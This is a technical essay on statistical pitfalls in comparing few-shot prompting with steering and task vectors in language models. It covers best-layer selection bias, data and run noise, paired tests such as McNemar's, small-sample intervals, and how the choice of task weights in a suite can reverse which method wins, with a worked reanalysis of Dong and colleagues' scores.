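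| Settings tried | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 32 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess of the best, in SDs | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.07 | 2.51 |

Scores from different layers are not independent, since the model answers the same 50 questions each time and neighboring layers have similar activations. An easy set of questions raises all ten scores together and gives no layer an advantage. If every two scores have correlation ρ, the expected excess is

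$$E[\max] - \mu = m_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of one score and m_K is the value in the table for K settings. With a correlation of 0.8, the best of ten layers would score 4.5 points too high instead of 10.

The excess is also smaller when the layers really differ. If one layer is far better than the rest, it will score highest on almost any set of questions, and its score will be about right. Da Silva and colleagues found that task vectors often did well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, which suggests that only a few layers were close to the best.

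Averaging over tasks reduces random error but not the bias from picking the best layer. Suppose the researcher has 18 tasks like this one and picks the best layer separately for each. The standard error of the average falls to about 1.5 points, but the 4.5-point excess remains because every task's score is too high. The steering method would appear to beat an equally good prompt by three standard errors. Choosing one layer for all 18 tasks would reduce the excess to about one point, because that single choice would be based on 900 questions.

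For function vectors, Da Silva and colleagues searched every layer, eight numbers of attention heads and eight strengths, which makes 2,048 settings in a model with 32 layers. They scored the settings on the same 50 word pairs and kept the best score for each model and task. They did this openly to give steering its best chance, which makes the failures they report more convincing but the successes harder to judge. Searching heads and strengths raised the share of cases within 10% of the 5-shot score from 20% to 52%, and luck must account for some of that increase. Some of it is surely real, because in one Mistral model the vector for capitals had little effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512.

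Yang and colleagues also chose strengths on their evaluation data, which they acknowledge "may introduce some optimism". Their risk is much smaller because they chose one strength per method, using averages over as many as 500 concepts.

### Equal searches on separate questions

The remedy is to tune on questions that appear in neither the extraction data nor the test set. Tan and colleagues used 40% of each dataset to extract the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% to test. The best layer was much the same for most datasets, so they fixed it at 13 for Llama and 21 for Qwen.

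A separate tuning set removes the upward bias, but it has to be large enough to show which settings are good. Hsu and colleagues chose among 20 strengths with ten prompts per task. At a true accuracy of 70%, a score on ten prompts has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so the search could easily miss the best strength. The test score would still be an unbiased estimate for the chosen strength, but it might be lower than the method can achieve.

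Few-shot prompting also has settings to tune, but researchers often leave them untuned when comparing methods. After measuring how much the order of demonstrations matters, Li and colleagues tried to find good orders. They scored up to 128 random orders on a development set, averaging over ten sets of demonstrations, and tested the best one on 500 other questions. They also reported the average over all the orders and the highest test score among them, which can't be identified without the test answers.

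On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach 98% of that highest score. On tasks where the model writes out an answer, 64 to 100 orders reached over 95%. Results stopped improving at about 250 development questions. Part of the remaining gap arises because luck inflates the highest test score. An order chosen for one math dataset did no better than a random order on another. Prompting therefore needs a separate search for each task, just as steering may need a separate layer for each.

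Leaving the prompt untuned can change which method wins a close comparison. If varying the order of the demonstrations gives a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten orders would be up to 3 points better than a random one. A researcher who tries 32 layers for the vector but only one order for the prompt gives steering an advantage of about that size, even if the tuning questions are separate from the test questions. A fair comparison gives both methods the same tuning questions and the same number of attempts, for example 32 layers against 32 orders or sets of demonstrations.

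Each run should also repeat the search. *Topological Steering* (2026) reports five seeds for a method of finding a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. All five runs beat the baseline, with a mean improvement of 0.0092 on the study's separation score and a standard deviation of 0.0022. But every run used the single layer configuration that an earlier search had selected, so the standard deviation covers only the randomness left after that choice. A new search might have picked another layer. To include this uncertainty, a researcher must draw new tuning questions and choose the layer again for every seed.

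## From repeated runs to an error bar on a difference

Suppose a researcher tunes few-shot prompting and a steering vector equally, then repeats the whole procedure five times, which gives five accuracies for each method. An error bar is easy to compute from these ten numbers but harder to interpret, because the variation it covers depends on what changed between runs.

### Data noise and run noise

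A score can vary because some questions are harder than others, so the result depends on which ones happen to be in the test. This is data noise. The model may also answer the same question differently on another run, which is run noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, writes A(x, ε) for the score on question x with random choices ε, and splits its variance accordingly:

$$\underbrace{\text{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{Var}_x\big[\text{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\text{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{run noise}}$$

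The data term is the variance across questions once the model's score on each question has been averaged over many runs. The run term is the variance between runs on each question, averaged over the questions.

Miller (2024) had already applied this split to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions, so the data variance is 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6. Averaging K answers per question divides only the run variance by K. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

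A standard deviation over seeds on a fixed test set measures only run noise. Wang gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions, where model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. If each model gives the same answers on every run, its standard deviation over seeds is zero. Yet a new set of 100 questions would typically move either score by 5 points, so B's lead is weak evidence that B is better.

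In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights, and compared the spread between models with the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Their results show how much a seed standard deviation can leave out. The last column below is their 95% interval divided by 1.96, which makes it comparable with a standard deviation.

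| Benchmark | Questions | SD over seeds | SE from the sample of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (everyday cause and effect) | 100 | 2.15 | 4.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

On the two small tests, the seeds account for about half as much uncertainty as the questions do. They account for more uncertainty than the questions only on MMLU, the largest test.

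Data noise doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the questions in the test. The country-to-capital task comes close to this case, because a researcher could test nearly all of the roughly 200 countries. Testing a random 50 of 200 still leaves data noise, but the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − 50/200), or about 0.87, because the sample covers a quarter of the countries. In a translation task, by contrast, the test words represent thousands of others, so data noise matters.

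Few-shot prompting adds a complication, because one draw of demonstrations affects every query in a run. Let σ_q² be the variance between queries, σ_d² the variance between draws of demonstrations, and σ_e² whatever is left, such as a demonstration that helps with one particular query. With R runs of N queries each, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NR} \;\;\text{(same queries in every run)}, \qquad \frac{\sigma_q^2}{NR} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NR} \;\;\text{(fresh queries)}$$

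Take a method with 80% accuracy, five runs of 50 queries, and draws of demonstrations that move the score by 2 points (σ_d = 0.02). Suppose that differences between queries make up three quarters of the remaining variance (σ_q² = 0.12, σ_e² = 0.04). In accuracy points, the researcher would then typically see:

| | Same 50 queries | Fresh 50 queries per run |
|---|---|---|
| SD over the five runs | 3.5 | 6.0 |
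| Reported SE (SD/√5) | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Actual SE | 5.1 | 2.7 |

Reusing the same queries in all five runs makes the scores vary less between runs, but their average is less certain than with fresh queries, and the reported error bar is less than a third of the right size. When each run draws fresh queries, its score includes both data noise and run noise, so dividing the standard deviation of the five scores by √5 gives the right error bar. The researcher then can't separate the spread due to queries from the spread due to demonstrations, but comparing two methods doesn't require that. The pool of queries must be large enough that the runs share few of them.

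### Standard errors for one method and for two

For the mean of n independent runs, the standard error is SD/√n. For a single run on N queries scored right or wrong, with a proportion p correct, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

If two methods ran on different queries with different demonstrations, their errors are independent and the variances add:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

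If both methods ran on the same material, the researcher can subtract first and average afterwards. With $D_i = A_i - B_i$ for each query or run i,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{\text{SD}(D)}{\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. A hard query lowers both scores, so much of its effect disappears from the difference. When the two methods have equal standard errors, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − r, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example says that it removes only a third, but this is a slip in the arithmetic. The example's sample-size estimate of 969 questions should be about 727.)

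Wang works out the gain on HumanEval for two typical models that solve about half of its 164 problems:

| Analysis | SE of the difference | Smallest gap with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Here p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good. Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold from 11 points to 8. Together they lower it to between 2 and 4, because pairing removes much of the data noise and averaging removes the run noise. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons of open models.

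When answers are simply right or wrong, a paired analysis needs only two counts. Suppose that both methods answer the same 200 queries, and that the prompt alone gets 22 right while the vector alone gets 12 right. The gap is 10 queries, or 5 points. The queries on which the methods agree cancel out, and the ratio of the gap to its standard error is roughly

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{22 - 12}{\sqrt{22 + 12}} \approx 1.7$$

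This is McNemar's test, and z has to reach 1.96 for p < 0.05. At accuracies of 80% and 75%, an unpaired analysis of the same gap would give a z of about 1.2. Wang shows that this test agrees closely with the paired formula and with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the queries. All three account only for variation from the choice of queries. If both methods used a single draw of demonstrations, the test cannot show whether the gap would hold with another draw.

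### Pairing a prompt with a vector

To pair prompting with steering, the researcher gives both methods the same demonstrations and the same queries in each run. For a task vector, one run goes like this:

1. Draw ten demonstrations, a dummy query, a set of tuning questions and a set of test queries, with no overlap between them.
2. Build the few-shot prompt from the ten demonstrations, and extract the vector from the same ten followed by the dummy query.
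3. Tune both methods on the tuning questions with equal effort.
4. Test both on the same queries and record the difference in accuracy.

The next run starts again from step 1. Here are five invented runs on a translation task with 500 fresh words each:

| Run | Prompting | Task vector | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 80 | 6 |
| 2 | 79 | 74 | 5 |
| 3 | 84 | 83 | 1 |
| 4 | 78 | 75 | 3 |
| 5 | 83 | 78 | 5 |
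| Mean | 82 | 78 | 4 |
| SD | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

The unpaired standard error is √(3.4²/5 + 3.7²/5), or about 2.2 points, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.2 to 9.2. The paired standard error is 2.0/√5, or 0.9, and the interval runs from 1.5 to 6.5. Both calculations use the same ten scores, but only the paired one shows that prompting is better. If a paper reported only 82 ± 3.4 and 78 ± 3.7, readers could not calculate the paired interval without the individual runs.

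Pairing helps only if good draws for one method are usually good for the other. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) makes this point about random seeds in simulated economies, where sharing them reduces variance to the extent that the two systems' outcomes are correlated seed by seed. Using the same seed number for a prompt and a steering vector does not reduce variance if the two programs use it to select different demonstrations.

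The size of the correlation is unknown for prompting and steering. The HumanEval gains come from pairs of similar models, whereas Braun and colleagues found that steering vectors with equal average effects can help on different questions, which would weaken the correlation. If the correlation were negative, the paired standard error would be larger than the unpaired one, but the paired error would still be the correct one to report.

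Many word-pair tests use greedy decoding, so there are no sampled answers to average, though averaging over draws of demonstrations still helps. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can turn run variance into data variance. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test with evenly spread difficulty, greedy decoding removes the run variance of 1/6 but triples the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays at 1/4, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

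Miller's alternative, which suits tasks with one-token answers, is to score the probability that the model assigns to the correct token. The researcher records that the model gave "Lima" a probability of, say, 0.7, rather than whether it wrote "Lima". In the evenly spread example, this removes two thirds of the variance without extra computation. But it measures something slightly different from accuracy, since a vector can raise the probability of the right answer without making it the most likely one. It is therefore better to report this score alongside accuracy than in place of it.

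### What three or five runs can establish

The intervals above use a larger multiplier than the familiar 1.96, because the standard deviation is itself an estimate. With few runs it is often too low by chance, and Student's t distribution allows for this. For n runs, the 95% interval for a mean, or for a mean paired difference, is

$$\bar{D} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{\text{SD}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where t is 4.30 for three runs and 2.78 for five. In multiples of the observed standard deviation:

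| Runs | 95% interval | True SD as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.48 SD | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | ± 1.24 SD | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | ± 0.72 SD | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| 20 | ± 0.47 SD | 0.8 to 1.5 |

Going from three runs to five halves the width of the interval, and halving it again takes about seven more runs. The last column shows that the standard deviations themselves are also imprecise. A method with an SD of 1.5 over five seeds is not necessarily more stable than one with an SD of 3.

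An interval computed with the multiplier 1.96 contains the true value only 88% of the time with five runs and 81% with three. With three runs, a reported mean ± SD is less than half as wide as the correct 95% interval.

Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, use the t distribution to predict the average someone else would get by repeating the same number of runs. That average has its own error, so the interval is √2 times as wide as a confidence interval for the mean, or ± 1.76 SD for five runs. They asked six models questions about compass directions up to 30 times each. With temperature zero and a fixed seed, three repeats were usually enough to narrow the interval to a width of one percentage point.

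However, their study used the same questions in every run, so the interval covers only the variation between runs. The smaller of their two tests had 100 questions, and at a score of 83% the standard error from the choice of questions is 3.7 points. Blackwell and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on this test 90 times through each of two providers and found a significant difference between 83.3% and 84.0%. This is good evidence that the two services behaved differently on these 100 questions, but it does not establish that either is better at compass directions in general.

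### How many queries and how many runs

The standard error formula for right-or-wrong answers gives the minimum uncertainty of any single run. Quadrupling the number of queries only halves this error. At 80% accuracy, it is 5.7 points with 50 queries, 2.8 with 200 and 1.0 with 1,700. The standard error of an unpaired difference between two such scores is 1.4 times as large, or 8 points with 50 queries per method.

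The floor also helps interpret other people's tables. Suppose a paper reports 80% with a standard deviation of 1 point over five seeds, on 50 queries. If each seed had drawn fresh queries from a large pool, a spread that small would occur about once in 500 times. The seeds almost certainly shared their queries, so the reported standard deviation leaves out most of the uncertainty.

Mathematics tests for reasoning models offer a parallel to small word-pair tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds each on AIME'24, which has 30 problems, and AMC'23, which has 40. One problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME'24 and 2.5 on AMC'23. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The upper end of that range is probably the gap between high and low runs, because the score on 30 independent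 right-or-wrong answers cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Even so, the variation was at least as large as the improvements that several new training methods had claimed over their base model. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests of this size.

Their seeds changed the sampled answers but not the problems. Those answers were long solutions, so the figures don't carry over to one-word tasks such as naming capitals. On either kind of task, though, each query in a 50-query test is worth 2 percentage points.

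The number of runs needed to detect a gap follows from the standard error. To count as significant at the 5% level, an observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 80% of experiments (80% power), the true gap d must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. With n unpaired runs per method, the standard error of the difference is SD × √(2/n), and solving for n gives

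$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2 \times \text{SD}^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\text{SD}^2}{d^2}$$

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) publish a table of such values in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks and found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, detecting a 2-point gap takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gap takes 36. Their runs also repeat the same tasks, so these run counts are enough to show that one agent does better on those 500 tasks, but they don't account for data noise.

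The number of paired runs needed is about 7.85 × SD²/d², where SD is now the standard deviation of the differences. In the translation example, detecting a 2-point gap would take about 50 runs per method without pairing and 8 with it. Both formulas are for a known standard deviation. Estimating it adds about one run per method without pairing and two with it, which brings the paired total in the example to 10. How to divide these runs between tasks depends on the budget, and testing several categories at once requires more runs.

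The same reasoning gives the number of queries needed for a single paired run. If the two methods disagree on 17% of queries, as in the example with 200 queries, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 3,300 queries. Similarly, in Kotawala's comparisons on four benchmarks of ordinary size, none of the seven gaps of 2 points or less met the standard of 5% significance and 80% power, while all 23 gaps above 5 points did. One draw of demonstrations cannot settle Hendel and colleagues' 2-point gap on naming capitals, because there are too few countries to query.

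### Normal approximations on small tests

Multiplying a standard error by 1.96 assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. The central limit theorem guarantees this approximately for averages of many independent scores, but it doesn't specify how many are enough. Miller bases the whole method on this theorem, and Wang considers it applicable once a test has more than about 100 questions.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, disagree. They simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracies and counted how often a 95% interval contained the truth. With 100 questions, the usual interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. The bootstrap was no better. The worst cases are scores near 0 or 100%. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives a standard error of zero.

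For a single score they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that would put the observed score within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true accuracy instead of the observed score. On a test with 50 queries, the two methods compare as follows:

| Correct answers | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
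| 40 of 50 | 69% to 91% | 67% to 89% |
| 48 of 50 | 91% to 101% | 87% to 99% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 93% to 100% |

The choice hardly matters when a method scores 80%, but it does matter for many word-pair tasks, where few-shot prompting can score close to 100% and the bare prompt close to zero. For comparing two methods on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that includes the correlation between the methods' results.

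They accept that the usual method is adequate when its assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests. Kotawala's opposing evidence comes from larger samples. In simulated paired tests with 500 questions, McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap both had false-positive rates within a percentage point of the intended 5%. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest using the Wilson or Bayesian interval for any task with 100 queries or fewer. This includes the tasks in a suite of 18 with 50 queries each, despite the total of 900 queries, at least when the researcher draws conclusions about single tasks.

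Still, a drop in coverage from 95% to 92.5% is smaller than the drop from using 1.96 with five runs, and leaving out data noise can reduce coverage far more. A Wilson interval doesn't fix either problem, because it accounts only for uncertainty from one run's queries.

### Queries that share demonstrations

The formula for right-or-wrong answers also assumes that the answers are independent. Answers to questions about the same passage usually are not, since a confusing passage makes all of its questions harder. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlations within each group of related questions. On the reading test DROP, which has many questions per passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which asks the same math problems in several languages, it was almost twice the ordinary one.

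With equal groups of m questions, clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect,

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where ρ is the correlation between two answers in the same group. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on math problems generated from templates by changing names and numbers. A test of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each came from a different template, but 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each.

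In a few-shot test, all queries that follow the same demonstrations form a group. Even a tiny correlation between answers in a group, ρ, can matter when the group is large. At 80% accuracy, a single answer has a variance of 0.16. If the score varies across draws of demonstrations with a standard deviation of 2 points, the draws contribute a variance of 0.02², or 0.0004, so ρ is 0.0025. With 50 queries per draw, the design effect is only 1.12. With 500, it is 2.25, and the true standard error is 1.5 times the one calculated by treating the answers as independent. Adding queries to a single draw cannot bring the standard error below 2 points.

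Wang recommends estimating run noise from the variation on each question instead of the spread of a few overall scores. In Wang's example with 100 questions and five runs, this makes the estimate about 500 times less variable. But this method requires the random choices to act on each question separately, as they do when a model samples its answers. It is unsuitable when questions share demonstrations, because one draw of demonstrations can raise or lower the whole run's score, and the method would miss most of that shared effect.

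Clustered formulas don't work well with five draws either, because they must estimate the variation between groups from only five groups. Qiu's 95% interval from resampling whole templates contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates but only 85% with ten. Qiu's remedy is to take the correlation from earlier results on the same benchmark. A simpler remedy for prompting and steering is to compute one difference between the two methods for each run and use the t interval on those differences. This counts five draws as five observations, however many queries each contains. Pairing also removes any part of the demonstration effect that the two methods share.

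Differences between methods can cluster by subject as well. Kotawala compared neighboring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, an exam with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth-ranked model led the fifth by 6.6 points, a gap that 432 independent questions would be enough to detect. But the lead came mainly from certain subjects. After treating each subject as a group, Kotawala estimated that detecting the gap would take 13,621 questions, more than the exam contains.

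## How an average over tasks can hide opposite results

If a steering vector beats prompting on verb forms but does worse on capitals, an average over tasks combines the two results in proportions that depend on which tasks the suite's creators chose. Adding more runs does not change this.

### Category gaps and their weights

Suppose a suite has N tasks, and n_c of them belong to category c. Let Δ_c be one method's average accuracy in that category minus the other's. The gap between the two task averages is then

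$$\Delta = \sum_c w_c\,\Delta_c, \qquad w_c = \frac{n_c}{N}$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the overall gap lies between the smallest and largest category gaps. If all the category gaps have the same sign, changing the weights can change the size of the lead but not which method leads. If the signs differ, either method can lead, depending on the weights.

A steering vector might beat prompting by 8 points on verb-form tasks and trail it by 8 on factual tasks such as recalling capitals. In a suite with equal numbers of both kinds of task, the average gap is zero. With three verb tasks for every factual one, the vector leads by 4 points, and with the opposite mix it trails by 4, even though the accuracies on each kind of task are the same in all three suites.

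An overall gap near zero can mean that two methods perform alike on every task, or that large differences cancel. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) labeled the questions in 54 existing benchmarks by subject and looked for such cancellation among 15 open models. Among pairs of models whose overall accuracy in English was within 5 points, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the typical pair differed by an average of 4.70 points per subject, ignoring the sign. Some of this contrast is expected, because absolute differences cannot cancel and sampling error alone keeps them above zero. Reversals are stronger evidence of opposite results, and 29.5% of all pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports.

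### Simpson's paradox

In the classic form of Simpson's paradox, one option is better in every group but worse overall, which can happen only if the groups have different weights for the two options. Some researchers use the name more loosely, for any disagreement between an overall result and the results for its parts. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) uses it this way to describe a side effect of training a model against one kind of bias. Overall, the training did not seem to make other biases worse, but in ambiguous contexts it worsened bias for three attributes, including disability.

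*Probability Reversal and the Disjunction Effect in Reasoning Systems* (2017) gives a medical example with full counts of successful treatments:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Study 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| Both studies | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Patients in study 1 did better than those in study 2 on either treatment. Study 1 contained 77% of the patients who received treatment 2, but only 25% of those who received treatment 1. If both treatments had been given to the same mix of patients as in the two studies combined, treatment 1 would have done better, at 83% compared with 78%.

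*Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) describes a well-known case, graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, yet most of the departments in the example admitted women at a higher rate than men. This was possible because men and women tended to apply to different departments.

When a prompt and a steering vector are both tested on every task in a suite, each category has the same weight in both averages. A method that leads in every category must therefore lead on average, so Simpson's paradox cannot occur. But the prompt's lead in some categories can still cancel the vector's lead in others when the scores are averaged.

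A researcher can accidentally reintroduce the paradox by testing the two methods on different mixes of questions. Suppose a prompt scores 76% on translation and 56% on two-way mappings, while a steering vector scores 74% and 51%. If nine tenths of the vector's questions are translations but only half of the prompt's are, the pooled scores are 72% for the vector and 66% for the prompt. The vector seems to be 6 points ahead, although it is worse on both tasks. Leaving out one method's failed tasks can have the same effect.

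*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) traces such reversals to the difference between averaging a score over groups and computing it once over the pooled data. For accuracy, the two calculations give the same result if every task has the same number of queries.

### A task vector against two demonstrations

A table by Dong and colleagues gives a clear example of opposite results cancelling out. They tested LLaMA 13B on knowledge, algorithmic, translation, linguistic and bijection tasks, with zero to four demonstrations in the final prompt. For each task, they generated 50 random test prompts and scored whether the next word was correct. They did this in five independent trials and reported the mean and standard deviation across trials.

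In the 0-shot case, each test prompt had its own vector, extracted from a separate prompt with ten demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore varied within a trial as well as between trials, unlike in a test that uses the same demonstrations for every query. The table also includes a variant that inserts vectors at several positions.

Dong and colleagues compare methods that have the same number of demonstrations in the final prompt. Someone deciding whether a stored vector can replace a short prompt needs to compare the vector on a prompt without demonstrations to ordinary few-shot prompting. With two demonstrations, the averages are nearly equal, at 72.26 for the vector and 72.92 for the prompt.

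| Category | Tasks | Vector, 0-shot | Prompt, 2-shot | Gap | SE of gap | Share of overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 4 | 68.80 ± 2.66 | 78.80 ± 3.30 | −10.0 | 1.9 | −1.2 |
| Algorithmic | 6 | 86.20 ± 1.61 | 85.07 ± 1.37 | +1.1 | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| Translation | 6 | 73.53 ± 0.91 | 75.67 ± 2.64 | −2.1 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Linguistic | 9 | 85.24 ± 1.80 | 76.80 ± 1.18 | +8.4 | 1.0 | +2.2 |
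| Bijection | 9 | 50.67 ± 2.32 | 56.49 ± 2.87 | −5.8 | 1.7 | −1.5 |
| All tasks | 34 | 72.26 ± 1.01 | 72.92 ± 0.59 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.7 |

The gap is the vector's accuracy minus the prompt's, and the last column multiplies it by the category's weight. The standard errors treat the trials of the two methods as independent. For knowledge tasks, for example,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2.66^2 + 3.30^2}{5}} \approx 1.9$$

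The vector leads on linguistic tasks by almost nine standard errors, but trails on knowledge tasks by more than five and on bijection tasks by about three and a half. The gaps on algorithmic and translation tasks are less than two standard errors each and could easily be noise. In the average, the 2.2 points the vector gains from linguistic tasks nearly offset what it loses on knowledge and bijection tasks.

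More trials would narrow the error bar on the overall gap of −0.7, but the large gaps on individual tasks would still cancel out. The averages therefore can't show that someone who needs capitals should choose a different method from someone who needs plurals.

These scores come from the June 2025 preprint. Dong and colleagues renamed their central conjecture from "Linear Combination" to "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" in the version they presented at ICLR in 2026. An online summary of that version gives the same 1-shot and 4-shot scores for LLaMA 13B as the preprint, so the 0-shot and 2-shot scores have probably not changed either.

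### Thirty-three tasks or thirty-four

Dong and colleagues write that they used 33 tasks, and they list eight in the bijection category. The printed scores fit only if that category had nine, so the weights in the table depend on correcting the paper's description.

With 50 prompts in each of five trials, a task contributes 250 answers. Eight tasks would contribute 2,000 answers, so every possible accuracy would be a multiple of 0.05%, which neither 50.67% nor 56.49% is. Nine tasks contribute 2,250 answers, and the two scores correspond to 1,140 and 1,271 correct answers.

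The overall averages agree with this. With weights of 4, 6, 6, 9 and 9, the vector's average is

$$\frac{4(68.80) + 6(86.20) + 6(73.53) + 9(85.24) + 9(50.67)}{34} = 72.26$$

The same weights give 72.92 for the prompt. Both results match the printed averages to the second decimal. Using eight bijection tasks would instead give 72.91 and 73.42. The missing task barely affects the comparison, but anyone reweighting the categories needs the correct number of tasks.

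### What favors the vector in this comparison

The design favors the vector because each vector uses five times as many demonstrations as the 2-shot prompt. The comparison is fair for someone who has plenty of solved examples and wants short prompts, but it does not show which method makes better use of two examples.

Dong and colleagues also report the vector's accuracy at the layer where it scored highest, which biases the result upward. Without that bias, the vector would probably trail by more on knowledge and bijection tasks and lead by less on linguistic ones. The bias would have to be more than 8 points to remove the linguistic lead. That seems unlikely with 450 linguistic prompts in each trial, although the size of the bias depends on whether they chose one layer for all the tasks or a separate one for each.

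### The same scores with other weights

If the category scores stay as they are and only the mix of tasks changes, the comparison comes out differently:

| Suite | Vector | 2-shot prompt | Gap | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks | 72.3 | 72.9 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Without bijection | 80.0 | 78.8 | +1.2 | 0.6 |
| Without linguistic | 67.6 | 71.5 | −3.9 | 0.8 |
| Equal weight for each category | 72.9 | 74.6 | −1.7 | 0.6 |
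| Category mix of Hendel and colleagues | 79.3 | 79.7 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

All five suites are reasonable. Without bijection tasks, the suite covers the four original categories, and the vector is ahead by about two standard errors. The suite in the last row also leaves out bijection tasks but weights the categories as Hendel and colleagues did, with six algorithmic tasks and four from each of the other three categories. With those weights, the prompt is slightly ahead because linguistic tasks count for less.

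Changing a few tasks would change which method has the higher average. The vector leads by a total of about 30 points on the 25 tasks outside the bijection category, and it trails by an average of 5.8 points per bijection task. It would therefore be slightly ahead overall with five bijection tasks but behind with six. Keeping all nine bijection tasks and adding three more linguistic tasks like the existing ones would also put the vector ahead.

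Neither number reflects how often people need such tasks. Dong and colleagues added bijection because their theory predicted that a single vector would fail on it, so more than a quarter of the suite consists of tasks chosen to expose a weakness. This was a sensible test of the theory, but it makes the overall average a poor guide to how useful task vectors are. The linguistic category is large partly because Dong and colleagues count each direction separately, so converting present tense to past and past to present are two tasks.

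Category weights matter much less when one method is clearly stronger. A 4-shot prompt beats the 0-shot vector in all five categories, by 1.9 to 16.5 points, so it wins under any weights. A 1-shot prompt loses to the vector in every category except knowledge, where it leads by 0.7 points. The choice of suite decides the winner mainly when the number of examples is between one and four, where the averages are close.

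Other benchmarks show the same dependence to varying degrees. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) warns that its model ranking depends heavily on which datasets it includes. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, two of which copied the subject mix of an existing benchmark. A model's English accuracy varied by 3.4 points on average across the four mixes. Individual models changed rank, but the broad order stayed the same.

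*FinTrace* (2026), a test of how models use financial tools, scores each of 13 models by averaging nine metrics. Changing the metrics' weights hardly affected the ranking. The same three models stayed at the top when any one metric was left out or when groups of metrics were given equal weight, and Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, never fell below 0.974. This kind of check needs no new model runs.

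### Equal weights for categories

One common remedy is to average within each category first and then average the categories. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) does this to keep categories with many benchmarks from dominating its score. If C is the set of categories, T_c the tasks in category c and s_t the score on task t, the result is

$$s = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\left(\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{t\in T_c}s_t\right)$$

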